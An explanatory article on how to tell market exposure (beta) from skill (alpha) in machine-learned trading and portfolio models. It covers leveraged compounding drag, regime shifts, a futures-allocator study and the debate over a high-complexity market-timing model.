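# Market exposure and regime failure in machine-learned trading and portfolio models

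## Market exposure, skill and market regimes

A learned allocator is a model trained on data that sets how much of a portfolio to put in each asset. Some are small neural networks that convert past prices into a percentage for each asset, and others are language models that take in prices and news and output an order. Developers mostly judge these models by the profit they would have made on past data. That profit can come from skill, meaning choosing assets or timing trades better than average, or from simply owning shares in years when shares rose, which a cheap index fund does just as well.

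Two models can show the same profit for these different reasons, then produce different results as soon as the market turns. The tools for telling them apart are old and fairly simple: a regression, a few ratios and some arithmetic about compounding.

### From data to holdings

*Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research up to August 2026, describes investing with machine-learned models as a sequence of steps. The model takes the information available at the time of the decision and condenses it, perhaps into a forecast. A decision rule turns the result into target holdings, expressed as weights, or fractions of the portfolio's capital, and a broker fills the orders. The net return is what remains after fees, price impact and borrowing costs. For example, a portfolio with 60% in a share fund that gains 2% and 40% in a bond fund that loses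 1% gains 0.8% before costs.

Models differ in which part of this chain they learn. A forecasting model learns to predict returns, and its training objective (the number that training pushes up or down) is the size of its prediction errors. A separate optimiser then converts the forecasts into weights. A direct policy outputs the weights without forecasting returns first. In *Deep Learning for Portfolio Optimization*, Zhang, Zohren and Roberts (2020) trained a network to set the weights of a handful of index funds, with the aim of raising the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk. *A Universal End-to-End Approach to Portfolio Optimization via Deep Learning* (2021) extends the idea to other objectives and to limits on position size and leverage, and plots the portfolio's changing market exposure next to its profits. Such objectives reward a model for being in the market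 whenever the market did well in the training years.

Reinforcement learning suits decisions that affect which options are available later. The model trades in a simulated market, receives a reward after each step, and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. The simulation usually replays historical prices, which do not react to the model's trades as a live market might. A prompted language model usually has no training on a trading objective. Its operator describes the task in words and supplies data and tools. TradingAgents, a 2024 system that Zhu and Cai review, assigns several copies of a model the roles of analyst, trader and risk manager and has them debate before it places an order.

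Developers test trading and portfolio models with backtests, which replay past data and record what a model would have earned. A stricter version, the walk-forward test, trains the model on one period, scores it on the next, then moves both periods forward and repeats. Each score therefore comes from data the model has not yet trained on. The test still cannot show how a model would perform in kinds of market that are missing from the data, and Zhu and Cai point out that an extra decade of prices adds only a few independent crises.

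### Beta, alpha and further factors

To separate market exposure from everything else, analysts take the portfolio's return in each period, say each month, and fit a line to it:

r_p − r_f = α + β(r_m − r_f) + ε

Here r_p is the portfolio's return, r_m the market's, and r_f the risk-free rate, usually the yield on short-term government bills. Subtracting r_f leaves the "excess" return, the part an investor earns for taking risk. The slope, beta, is how much the portfolio's return moves, on average, when the market's moves by one point. The intercept, alpha, is the average return left over after the market part is gone. The last term, ε, collects the month-to-month noise and averages zero. Ang, Chen and Xing (2005), in *Downside Risk*, write the same quantities as formulas:

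β = cov(r_p, r_m) / var(r_m)
α = average excess return of the portfolio − β × average excess return of the market

The regression also gives R², the share of the variation in the portfolio's returns that the market's movements explain. This is different from the share of the profit that came from the market. *Three Essays on Hedge Funds* (Bongartz, 2024) studied 432 long/short equity funds, which buy shares they think are underpriced and sell borrowed shares they think are overpriced. Market beta explained about 35% of the variation in their returns. The average fund earned 0.81% a month after fees, with an alpha of 0.42%, so roughly half of the average return came from market exposure and interest. The funds provided their documents voluntarily, so the alpha may be overstated.

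A regression can also include factors other than the market. A factor is a common source of return, such as the market, company size, growth or momentum. Bongartz uses six, each with its own slope: the market, size (small companies against large), value (cheaply valued against expensive), profitability (strong against weak), corporate investment (cautious against aggressive) and momentum (recent winners against recent losers). A model that has learned to buy last year's winners can show substantial alpha when the regression includes only the market, and none when it also includes momentum. Alpha is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which factors the regression includes, and Zhu and Cai use the word only for the intercept of a stated risk model. The choice of market matters as much. An allocator that holds mostly government bonds may have almost no beta to shares, yet its whole profit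 may come from a long rise in bond prices. A hidden exposure is a bet on a factor or market that a strategy's reported return or stated aim does not reveal.

Alpha is hard to detect in a short record. If the noise term has a monthly standard deviation of 3%, the standard error on alpha after 24 months is about 3% ÷ √24, or 0.6 percentage points a month. Even an excellent true alpha of 0.5% a month would then be statistically indistinguishable from zero.

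### Exposure, leverage and the usual scores

A long-only portfolio contains only assets the investor has bought. Other portfolios also include short positions, in which the investor sells borrowed assets, hoping to buy them back for less. *Hedge Fund Leverage* (Ang, Gorovyy and van Inwegen, 2010) sets out the standard measures of exposure. If a fund with $100 of investors' money buys $130 of shares and sells $30 short, its gross exposure is the sum of the two sides, or 160% of capital, and its net exposure is the difference, or 100%. Leverage means holding more exposure than capital, through a broker's loan or derivatives. The US Office of Financial Research's *Hedge Fund Monitor* measures it as gross assets divided by net assets.

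Neither figure is beta. Bongartz gives the link:

β of portfolio = (long exposure × β of the shares bought) − (short exposure × β of the shares sold)

A fund with $100 of capital that holds $130 of shares with a beta of 1.2 and shorts $30 of shares with a beta of 0.8 has a beta of 1.56 − 0.24 = 1.32, although its net exposure is 100%. For the same reason, a fund with equal dollars long and short can have a nonzero beta. A long-only portfolio of volatile technology shares can have a beta above one without any borrowing, and heavy borrowing doesn't necessarily produce a high beta. In the sample of Ang, Gorovyy and van Inwegen, funds trading small price gaps between related bonds and derivatives had average gross leverage of 4.8, against 1.6 for equity funds. *Leverage and Risk in Hedge Funds*, a working paper from the Office of Financial Research, uses regulatory filings and finds a strong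 negative relationship between a fund's leverage and the risk of the assets it holds.

Nearly every backtest includes the Sharpe ratio and drawdown. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility (the standard deviation) of returns. Drawdown is the fall in a portfolio's value from its highest point so far. For example, a portfolio that goes from 100 to 140 and then to 105 is in a drawdown of 25%. The Sharpe ratio does not measure how much market exposure a portfolio has. If an index averages 6% a year above the risk-free rate with 16% volatility, its Sharpe ratio is 0.375. A portfolio that holds one and a half times as much of the index, borrowing at the risk-free rate, averages 9% above that rate with 24% volatility, so its Sharpe ratio is also 0.375. Drawdown does change with the amount held, which is one reason to use both scores.

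### Beta 1.5 in a rise, a fall and a sideways market

If the risk-free rate is zero, a portfolio with no skill (zero alpha) and a beta of 1.5 gains 30% in a year when the index gains 20%. Anyone who compares the two returns sees ten points of outperformance and may well call it skill, but the regression attributes all 30 points to the market (1.5 × 20). The next year, the index loses 20% and the portfolio loses 30%. Over the two years, the index is down 4% (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96) and the portfolio is down 9% (1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91).

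That 9% is more than one and a half times 4%. The extra loss comes from compounding, which is easiest to see when the index ends where it started. If the index rises 10% and then falls 9.09%, it returns to its starting point. A portfolio with a beta of 1.5 gains 15% and then loses 13.64%, ending about 0.7% down. At a beta of 2, it gains 20% and then loses 18.18%, ending about 1.8% down. After ten such round trips, the beta-1.5 portfolio is down 6.6% and the beta-2 portfolio is down 16.8%, while the index is back where it began.

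The loss depends on holding beta constant. Zhao (2026), in *Preying on Leveraged ETFs*, gives the example of an exchange-traded fund that promises twice an asset's daily return. The fund starts with 100 of investors' money and 100 of debt, which gives it 200 of exposure. If the asset falls 10%, the holding shrinks to 180, and the investors own 80 after the debt. Exposure is now 2.25 times capital, so the fund must sell 20 to get back to two. After a rise, it must buy. An investor who borrowed once and then left the position alone would break even, apart from interest, if the asset returned to its starting price. A learned allocator that resets its weights daily as fractions of current capital behaves like the fund. If its output stays at 150%, it must buy after every rise and sell after every fall.

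Murray and Sammon (2026), in *The Costs and Benefits of Leveraged ETFs*, give an approximation for the gap this opens between the portfolio's compounded (logarithmic) return and L times the asset's:

−½ × L × (L − 1) × (sum of squared daily returns)

L is the multiple of the asset that the fund holds. Because the returns are squared, the loss grows with the square of volatility. L × (L − 1) is zero at L = 1 and negative between zero and one, so a portfolio in that range earns a little from constant rebalancing in a sideways market. Only portfolios with exposure above one or below zero incur this loss. An allocator at beta 0.6 may lose money in a flat market, but for other reasons. For a full year in which the asset ends where it began, *Rational Pricing of Leveraged ETF Expense Ratios* (2021) gives the loss as 1 − exp[−σ²L(L − 1)/2], where σ is annual volatility. The last column below applies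 that formula at a volatility of 20%.

| Constant beta | Index +20% | Index −20% | Index +10%, then −9.09% | Flat year, 20% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +10% | −10% | +0.2% | +0.5% |
| 1 | +20% | −20% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | +30% | −30% | −0.7% | −1.5% |
| 2 | +40% | −40% | −1.8% | −3.9% |

Compounding helps leveraged funds when the underlying asset rises steadily. In Murray and Sammon's example, an asset gains 10% on each of two days, or 21% in total, and a fund with double daily leverage gains 44%, more than twice as much. They also estimate that investors made more than $100 billion from leveraged funds on broad share indices, over $40 billion more than the same money would have made in the indices themselves. They attribute this to rising markets and modest costs, and find no sign that the investors timed their purchases well. The funds themselves follow a fixed rule, so these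 large profits came from high beta rather than skill. Performance also depended heavily on volatility. Among long funds at least three years old, 19 of the 27 whose underlying asset had daily volatility below 1.5% beat that asset, but none of the 17 with daily volatility above 2% did.

### Market regimes

A market regime is a period when returns, volatility and correlations behave fairly consistently. Examples include a long, calm rise, a crash, and a range-bound market, which moves up and down without a lasting trend. A regime shift is a change from one regime to another, after which patterns learned earlier may no longer hold.

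For a portfolio with constant leverage, the order of returns within a regime matters as well as their size. In *Compounding Effects in Leveraged ETFs*, Hsieh, Chang and Chen (2025) show that such a portfolio beats its target multiple when returns tend to continue in the same direction and falls short when they tend to reverse. They find this pattern in about 20 years of data on funds tracking the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100. They also argue that the usual account, in which volatility erodes the returns of leveraged funds, is incomplete, because a fund on average matches or beats its target multiple if each day's return is independent of the last. Murray and Sammon, however, say the drag appears even with independent returns.

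These positions are compatible because one concerns the average outcome and the other the median. If an asset rises or falls 10% with equal odds on each of two days, a fund that keeps twice the exposure has four equally likely outcomes of +44%, −4%, −4% and −36%. They average zero, as Hsieh and colleagues would predict, because the gain on the path that rises both days offsets the losses on the other three. The median outcome is −4%, which is the drag. A backtest covers only one path, and if that path happens to trend upward, constant leverage will look very good.

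The rebalancing can also increase the volatility that reduces returns. Korea listed sixteen leveraged funds on two large chip makers in May 2026. Zhao estimates that the funds' own trades, and speculation ahead of them, raised the annualised volatility of one of the chip makers, SK Hynix, from 100% to 136.7%. The drag is proportional to the square of volatility, so this increase nearly doubles it. Few learned allocators are anywhere near large enough to have this effect alone.

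### When beta moves

A model's beta can change when its holdings do, so a single figure can misstate its exposure at a given time. Suppose an allocator runs at a beta of 0.2 for nine months and 1.5 for the next three, which averages about 0.5 over the year. If the index drops 20% at the end of the year, while beta is still 1.5, the portfolio loses 30% rather than the roughly 10% implied by the average.

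Bongartz found a milder version of this in human-run funds. Across 25,119 month-end records from 2000 to 2022, net exposure averaged 39.4% of capital but typically moved about 15 points a month. It rose with the market and fell in drawdowns, partly because managers let it drift. For example, a fund with $100 of capital, $100 long and $50 short has net exposure of 50%. If every share rises 10%, the fund has $110 long, $55 short and $105 of capital, so its net exposure rises to 52.4% without any trades. Money flowing in and out of funds also changed exposure, and managers who launched funds after a strong market chose higher targets. Exposure that builds up in these ways is highest near a market peak.

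The common remedy is a rolling beta, which repeats the regression over the latest 12 or 24 months. It lags because most of the data in the window is old. Among the quarter of funds whose net exposure changed most, Bongartz found that last month's actual net exposure explained about 16 percentage points more of the variation in returns than a rolling beta did. Someone testing a learned allocator has its daily weights, so they can calculate its actual exposure by multiplying each weight by that asset's beta and adding the results. The asset betas also change over time. *dsp* (2026), a paper on time-series software, models the beta of the chip maker Nvidia as a path over 229 months, with uncertainty bands. For individual US shares, *Estimating Stock Market Betas via Machine Learning* (Drobetz, Hollstein and colleagues, 2024) found that machine-learned estimates gave the smallest forecasting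 and hedging errors, with random forests (averages of many decision trees) doing best overall.

A changing beta also distorts alpha. If the index gains 10% one month and loses 10% the next, a portfolio with a beta of 1.5 in the first month and 0.5 in the second gains 15% and then loses 5%. Regressing the portfolio's returns on the index's gives a slope of exactly one and an intercept of 5% a month, even though the portfolio held only the index, in varying amounts. If the betas are swapped, the intercept is −5%. The regression can't distinguish good timing from luck, and luck is plausible, since only 6% of the funds Bongartz studied showed timing ability at the 5% significance level, about what chance alone would produce.

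One partial check is to measure beta separately in good and bad markets. Ang, Chen and Xing compute a downside beta from periods when the market's excess return is below its average, and an upside beta from periods when it is above. A portfolio with an upside beta of 0.8 and a downside beta of 1.4 captures less of the market's rises than of its falls, which an overall beta near one would hide. The split is useful for describing what a portfolio did, but less reliable as a forecast. Ang, Chen and Xing found that shares with high downside betas earned a premium of about 6% a year. However, *Symmetric and Asymmetric Market Betas and Downside Risk* (Levi, Welch and Karolyi, 2020) found that a share's overall beta predicts its later downside beta better than its past downside beta does, and that high past downside betas were not followed by higher returns. Noise is probably part of the reason,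 because each half of the split rests on fewer observations.

### Two claims

People who say that a trading model "just rides the market" may be making either of two claims, which rest on different evidence. The market-exposure claim is that most of the model's return is beta times the market's return, with little or no alpha. The high-beta claim is that the model's beta is above one, so it should lose more than the market when the market falls and gradually lose money when the market is range-bound.

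An allocator with a beta of 0.6 and zero alpha makes 12% when the index makes 20% and loses 12% when the index loses 20%. Its return comes entirely from market exposure, but its beta is low, and it may be marketed on its small drawdowns. A fund with a beta of 1.4 and a large, well-measured alpha has a high beta but also earns returns that market exposure does not explain. Zhu and Cai warn that a long-only trading agent can profit in a bull market through beta, "while adding no security-selection value", but this warning does not specify how large the beta is. Testing whether market exposure explains an agent's returns requires an alpha with its standard error and a named list of factors. Testing whether its beta is high requires measuring beta itself, preferably through time, because a large profit in a rising year is not enough to establish it.

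## A futures allocator whose equity profits came mostly from the market

*End-to-End Parametric Portfolio Policies for Cross-Asset Futures Timing* (Pollok and Robik, 2026) tests two learned allocators on sixteen futures contracts and measures how much of the profit was alpha and how much was beta. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, and a trader can take either side with little money down. The sixteen contracts cover US share indices, US government bonds, currencies, energy, metals and grains. They are among the most heavily traded on CME Group's exchanges, so little of the return is likely to be compensation for holding assets that are hard to sell.

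One allocator is an LSTM, a network that processes a series one day at a time and keeps a running memory. The other is a transformer, which processes every day in its window at once and learns which days matter most. Both take daily returns as input and output a weight for each contract. Pollok and Robik also tried adding measures of trend, volatility and correlation, which improved the fit to the training data but gave no stable gain on later data.

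### Training on the Sharpe ratio

Neither network forecasts returns. The portfolio's return on day t is the sum of yesterday's weights times today's returns, and training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to make this loss as small as possible:

R_P,t = Σ w_i,t−1 × R_i,t
Loss(θ) = − (average of R_P) / (standard deviation of R_P)

The loss is the negative Sharpe ratio. It subtracts no risk-free rate because a futures position ties up almost no capital, so the position's return is already roughly an excess return.

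The network's last layer converts a score s for each contract into a weight, using a formula called a signed softmax:

w_i = sign(s_i) × exp(|s_i|) / Σ exp(|s_j|)

Scores of 1, 0.5 and −0.5 become weights of 45%, 27% and −27%. The absolute weights add up to 100%, so the model can never hold cash. Even a score close to zero produces a position, long or short depending on its sign. The model can reduce its market exposure only by shorting something.

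The formula also limits beta. Pollok and Robik measure beta against an equal-weighted portfolio of the same contracts, so a model that buys them all in equal amounts has a beta of exactly one. A model can exceed that only by concentrating on the contracts that swing most. The equity portfolio contains only three US share indices (the S&P 500, Nasdaq-100 and Russell 2000), which mostly move together, so its beta could hardly rise far above one. The study is therefore a poor test of whether learned allocators drift towards high beta, though it is a good test of whether the profit came from market exposure.

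### Results against three simple rules

Pollok and Robik used data from 2000 to 2024. In a walk-forward test, they trained each model on the first 40% of the data and then retrained it roughly every four years. They ran the test once for each of the six asset classes and once for all sixteen contracts pooled, where the test period was 2011–2024. They compared the networks with three rules. Equal weighting gives every contract the same weight. Risk parity weights each contract in inverse proportion to its volatility over the past 60 days. Trend following buys contracts that rose over the past 12 months and shorts those that fell.

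Sharpe ratios before trading costs were as follows:

| Contracts | Equal weighting | Risk parity | Trend following | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sixteen | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Share indices | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Interest rates | −0.09 | −0.19 | 0.43 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Currencies | −0.36 | −0.37 | 0.25 | −0.24 | 0.11 |
| Metals | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
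| Energy | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Agriculture | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.34 |

On the pooled portfolio, the transformer came first by 0.03. To test that lead, Pollok and Robik used a bootstrap, which builds thousands of alternative histories by reshuffling roughly month-long blocks of the real one. The transformer had a 0.99 probability of being better than risk parity and 0.68 of being better than trend following, but only 0.59 of being better than equal weighting, which is close to even odds. The transformer's 0.55 is an average over three copies of the model that started training from different random settings, and results varied widely from copy to copy.

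The two networks differ much more clearly once trading costs are included. On the pooled portfolio, the LSTM replaced about 17% of its holdings a day and the transformer about 2%. At a cost of 2 basis points (0.02%) of the amount traded, the LSTM loses about a third of its return and its Sharpe ratio falls from 0.50 to 0.33, while the transformer's falls only slightly, to 0.54. At 10 basis points, the LSTM loses money and the transformer's Sharpe ratio falls to 0.50, just below equal weighting's.

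The networks scored best on the share indices. Both have Sharpe ratios significantly above zero (t-statistics of about 3), even after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold because seven portfolios were tested. But equal weighting and risk parity also pass this test, and anyone who held US shares in this period would have earned a return significantly above zero.

### How much was alpha

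Pollok and Robik regressed each network's returns on those of the equal-weighted portfolio for the same asset class. Alphas are annual, and an asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

| Contracts | LSTM beta | Transformer beta | LSTM alpha | Transformer alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share indices | 0.50 | 0.63 | +3.9%* | +0.8% |
| Interest rates | 0.18 | 0.52 | +0.1% | −0.3% |
| Currencies | 0.31 | 0.22 | −0.6% | +0.5% |
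| Metals | 0.41 | 0.67 | −0.1% | +1.4% |
| Energy | 0.56 | 0.75 | −0.4% | +0.3% |
| Agriculture | 0.38 | 0.47 | −4.9% | +2.0% |

All the betas are below one and significantly different from zero, but only one of the twelve alphas is significant. One false positive in twelve tests at the 5% level would not be surprising, and the significance marks for the alphas aren't corrected for multiple testing. Separate tests for market timing also found nothing significant. The analysis omits the pooled portfolio, so we can't tell from the published figures how much of its 0.55 came from market exposure.

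The evidence is fairly firm that the equity transformer's profits came mostly from the market. The transformer returned 12% a year with 15% volatility, while equal weighting returned 15% with 19% volatility. A beta of 0.63 on a 15% market return accounts for about 9.5 of the 12 points. The volatility not explained by the market is roughly 9% a year, which over 14 years gives a standard error on alpha of about 2.4 points, so an alpha of 0.8% is well within one standard error of zero.

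The LSTM is harder to judge because its reported figures disagree. It returned 9% with 10% volatility, about half the volatility of equal weighting. Its beta of 0.50 accounts for 7.5 points of that return, which leaves an alpha of 1.5%, but the regression table gives 3.9%. The transformer's figures disagree in the other direction, leaving about 2.5% where the table gives 0.8%. Both gaps are too large to be explained by rounding, and they reverse which network looks more skilled. On either set of numbers, more than half of each network's equity return came from the market. The claim that the LSTM also had real skill relies on the 3.9% alpha, so it deserves more caution than that figure's reported statistical significance suggests.

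The transformer's worst drawdown was larger than its average beta implies. An equal-weighted portfolio of the share indices fell 40% at worst. At a steady beta of 0.50, the LSTM would have fallen about 20%, close to its actual worst fall of 19%. At a steady beta of 0.63, the transformer would have fallen about 25%, but it fell 36%. Its exposure was probably well above its average when the market dropped, or its bets between the three indices lost money at the same time.

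The same kind of exposure lost money in currencies, where the market was not rising. The euro and yen contracts, held in equal amounts, lost about 3% a year. The LSTM kept a beta of 0.31 to them and lost about 1% a year, while trend following made money. Both currencies had gained against the dollar during much of the first training period, so the LSTM may have kept a position that used to be profitable, although Pollok and Robik do not test this.

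### Why training finds the market

Market exposure is what one should expect from training on past profit, even when the training works perfectly. Suppose no asset has any alpha, so that each asset's return is its beta times the market's return plus noise of its own:

r_i = β_i × r_m + ε_i

Averaging over the training years, and writing averages as avg(·), a portfolio with fixed weights earns

avg(r_p) = avg(r_m) × Σ w_i β_i + Σ w_i avg(ε_i)

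The first term is the market's average return times the portfolio's beta. Each extra unit of weight on asset i adds β_i × avg(r_m) + avg(ε_i) to the total. If the market rose in training, this amount tends to be largest for the assets with the highest betas, so training on average return shifts money towards them.

When the market returns 15%, an asset with a beta of 1.6 returns 24% and one with a beta of 0.8 returns 12%. A long-only model that maximises past return puts everything in the first asset. If the market then returns −15%, they return −24% and −12%, and the model holds the worse one. The optimisation worked correctly, but the first asset's 12-point advantage in the training data came from its greater exposure to a rising market.

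Noise can reverse the ranking. If each asset's own noise has an annual volatility of 20% and the market returns an average of 15% a year over nine years of training, the low-beta asset would come out ahead by luck only about one time in ten.

Replacing average return with the Sharpe ratio changes part of this. Leverage leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged, but reversing every position flips its sign. The objective is therefore indifferent to the size of a position but still favours whichever direction made money. For a portfolio with no alpha,

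Sharpe ratio = β_p × avg(r_m) / √(β_p² × σ_m² + σ_ε²)

where σ_m is the market's volatility and σ_ε is the volatility of the portfolio's own noise. Without noise, a beta of 0.5 and a beta of 1.5 score exactly the same. With noise, the high-beta asset can lose its advantage altogether. Take a market that averages 6% with 16% volatility. An asset with a beta of 1.6 and 30% noise has a Sharpe ratio of 0.24, while one with a beta of 0.8 and 10% noise has 0.30. Training on average return would choose the first asset, and training on the Sharpe ratio would prefer the second.

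Without alpha, the highest Sharpe ratio a portfolio can reach is the market's own, here 0.375, which it reaches by diversifying away its noise. So a network that has learned nothing else does best in training by holding the market, in any amount. Pollok and Robik explain their results in much the same way, arguing that a steady exposure below one is a natural solution to the Sharpe objective in markets that drift upward.

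Even a model that finds real alpha can raise its Sharpe ratio by keeping market exposure. When the alpha is uncorrelated with the market, the best achievable ratio is the square root of the sum of the two squared ratios. An alpha source with a ratio of 0.5, combined with the market's 0.375, reaches 0.625. Dropping the market would lower the ratio by 0.125, so training will keep the exposure unless the developer constrains or penalizes market correlation.

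Wood, Roberts and Zohren (2026) point out in *DeePM* that, for a fixed number of observations n, the t-statistic of the average return is √n times the Sharpe ratio, so maximising one maximises the other. They see this as an advantage because it steers training away from profits that depend on a few lucky days. But the t-statistic measures how reliably a portfolio made money, whatever the source. Equal weighting of the share indices takes no skill, yet its Sharpe ratio of 0.78 over 14 years gives a t-statistic of about 2.9.

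### The same objective with different betas

DeePM is a network that trades 50 futures, tested on data from 2010 to 2025. When Wood and colleagues trained it on the plain Sharpe ratio, it held positions for about 18 days on average, and they describe the result as a "slow-moving beta strategy". Its returns had a correlation of 0.62 with a passive benchmark that stays long in everything, and its Sharpe ratio after costs was 0.68, against 0.50 for the benchmark. They then divided the training history into short windows and added a term that rewards better performance in the worst windows. The holding period fell to about 7 days and the correlation to 0.52, while the Sharpe ratio rose to 0.93.

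The label slightly overstates the market exposure of the first, plain version. Wood and colleagues rescale every strategy to 10% volatility, so a strategy's correlation with the benchmark equals its beta. The plain version earned about 6.8% a year. Its correlation was 0.62 and the benchmark returned 5%, so market exposure accounts for 0.62 × 5%, or 3.1%. By this measure, that is less than half of its return and a smaller share than in Pollok and Robik's equity portfolios.

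The number of assets and the freedom to short them seem to matter more than the objective. In *A Universal End-to-End Approach to Portfolio Optimization via Deep Learning*, an LSTM trained on the Sharpe ratio traded 735 US stocks from 2001 to 2021. Its beta to the S&P 500 was 0.017 when it could short and 0.767 when it could only buy. The first figure is low partly because the portfolio's volatility was only 2.3% a year, but even scaled up to the index's volatility, its beta would be only about 0.14. A model can hedge hundreds of stocks against one another in many ways, but it has very few ways to hedge three share indices that rise and fall together, and little left to earn if it hedges them fully.

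Portfolios that can short are also at risk. Pollok and Robik's networks could short freely and still ended up with positive betas in every asset class. They took their weight formula from the stock study and their transformer's design from Kisiel and Gorse (2022). That paper, *Portfolio Transformer for Attention-Based Asset Allocation*, reported Sharpe ratios of 2.25 on four exchange-traded funds, 1.51 on 24 commodity futures and 2.00 on 500 stocks, in tests starting in 2016. It gave no betas, so its results can't be split in the same way. The nearest comparison is commodities, where Pollok and Robik's transformer had Sharpe ratios between 0.25 and 0.35. Their commodity portfolios contained only two or three contracts each and covered other years, which may account for some of this large difference.

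A model can also use the Sharpe objective to time a single market. *Reinforcement Learning for Trading* (Moody and Saffell, 1998) tested a system that went long or short the S&P 500 using 84 financial and economic series, retraining every year on the previous 20 years. In a simulation from 1970 to 1994, it had a Sharpe ratio of 0.83 after costs, against 0.34 for buying and holding the index. Much of the gain came from short positions during the 1974 oil shock, the 1987 crash and other bad periods, and constant market exposure could not have produced that part. The paper did not report an alpha or a beta, and a handful of well-timed exits in 25 years is a small sample.

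Newer evidence on timing is less encouraging. Barendse and Cheng (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, developed tests that allow for errors in a model's return forecasts as well as noise in returns. They applied them to portfolios built from machine-learned forecasts for a large panel of US stocks. Some portfolios that bought the stocks with the best forecasts and shorted those with the worst had significantly higher Sharpe ratios than the market. None of the strategies that used the forecasts to vary their exposure to an index significantly beat any benchmark. This fits the futures results, where the networks had few assets to choose between and so had to rely mostly on timing.

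### Market exposure as a product

Pollok and Robik argue that their transformer is still a useful allocator. It had the highest Sharpe ratio on the pooled portfolio, trades little and keeps nearly all of its return after realistic costs. They present it as a risk-efficient way to hold markets, not as market-neutral alpha. They consider daily trading in very liquid contracts a hard test, and suspect that a network could learn more from higher-frequency data or a wider range of contracts.

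Investors often pay for market exposure, and a model that delivers it steadily and cheaply is legitimate. Futures positions are also easy to scale, so a client who wants more risk can hold more of the same portfolio. But an investor could have matched the equity transformer's beta by putting 63% of their capital into the equal-weighted share indices and keeping the rest in cash. Their Sharpe ratio would have been 0.78, compared with the transformer's 0.80, and their worst fall would have been about 25%, compared with 36%.

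The case for the transformer is stronger on the pooled portfolio, where it almost certainly improved on risk parity, a rule many professional investors use. But equal weighting, which needs no training, did about as well.

The exposure's value therefore depends on what the buyer thinks it is. The equity transformer would have served its buyers reasonably well if it had been sold for the price of an index fund and described as "about 0.6 of the equity market, no reliable alpha". A 2% annual fee, charged on the claim that the returns came from skill, would have cut its Sharpe ratio from 0.80 to about 0.67, below that of holding the three indices.

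## The dispute over a complex market-timing model

Barendse and Cheng found no significant gain from using machine-learned forecasts to decide how much of an index to hold. A much-discussed model by Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) does only this. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (*Journal of Finance*), they argue that models with far more parameters than data points predict US share returns better than small ones. Their model trades only the US stock market, in amounts that change every month, so any advantage over passive holding has to come from timing rather than from picking shares. Critics accept that the timing made money in the historical data but dispute whether the model learned it.

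### How the model works

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) describe the method in *The Virtue of Complexity*, a set of slides on the same work. They use monthly data from 1926 to 2020. The model's 15 monthly inputs are the market's return in the previous month and 14 standard economic predictors, such as the dividend yield, inflation and the Treasury bill rate.

It then expands these 15 numbers into as many as 12,000. To make one new feature, the program draws 15 random weights ω, multiplies each predictor in G by its weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a wave:

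S_i = sin(2 × ω_i · G)

Half of the features use a cosine instead. The result is equivalent to a two-layer neural network whose first layer is random and never trained.

Ridge regression then finds a coefficient b_i for each feature by making this sum as small as possible over the latest 12 months:

average squared forecast error + z × Σ b_i²

With 12,000 coefficients and 12 data points, infinitely many solutions fit the past year perfectly. The penalty z favours small coefficients. In the "ridgeless" version, z approaches zero, and the regression produces the smallest coefficients that fit all 12 months exactly.

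The position equals the forecast, so a forecast of 1% puts 1% of capital into the market and a forecast of −1% shorts the same amount. The scale is arbitrary because leverage doesn't affect the Sharpe ratio. The walk-forward test repeats these steps every month.

Kelly and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the Sharpe ratio keeps rising as features are added, although statisticians would normally expect a model like this to fail on new data. The model does fail with 12 features and 12 months of data. Only one set of coefficients then fits the data perfectly, and it tends to be extreme, so the bets swing wildly. With more features, many sets fit perfectly and the model uses the one with the smallest coefficients. These shrink as features are added, which makes the bets steadier. The paper's advice is to "use the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of features.

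In the historical test, the most complex models had an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 and an alpha with a t-statistic of 2.9. Kelly and colleagues call the strategy "long-only at heart" because it almost never bet on a fall, although its design allowed short positions. It also cut its position to nearly zero before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period, all except the short one of 1945. They interpret both behaviors as learned from the data. In a companion paper, *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022), they report that performance also rises with complexity in other markets, including bonds, commodities and currencies.

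In a conference discussion of the paper, Kaniel (2022) praised the theory but pointed out that average returns were lower late in the sample, when the model also made fewer and smaller purchases. Kaniel also asked whether it was possible to find out why the strategy stayed long and why it sold before recessions.

### From 12,000 features to a trend rule

By August 2025, at least six papers had challenged the findings, according to Brown (2025), in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, gives the fullest answer to Kaniel's question. It begins with some algebra. Whenever a regression has more features than months of data, its ridgeless forecast is a weighted sum of the market returns in the training window:

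forecast = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … + w_12 r_12

Here r_1 is the latest month's return and r_12 the oldest. Each weight depends on how closely the predictors that preceded that month's return resemble the predictors now. With thousands of random features, this resemblance reduces to a simple function of the 15 original predictors:

similarity = exp(−2 × squared distance between the two months' predictors)

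The regression also adjusts for how similar the 12 training months are to one another. Nagel rebuilt the forecasts from these similarities, with one small correction, and the rebuilt forecasts had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the 12,000-feature model.

Most of the predictors move slowly. This month's dividend yield is usually closer to last month's than to last year's, so recent returns get the largest weights, which makes this a form of momentum strategy. When the predictors become volatile, every past month looks less like the present, so all the weights shrink and the position shrinks with them. The result is momentum scaled by volatility. Nagel approximates it with a rule that needs no regression:

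position = (0.05 / v) × (12r_1 + 11r_2 + … + 1r_12) / 78

where v is the average variance of the 15 predictors over the past year, and 78 is the sum of the weights from 12 down to 1.

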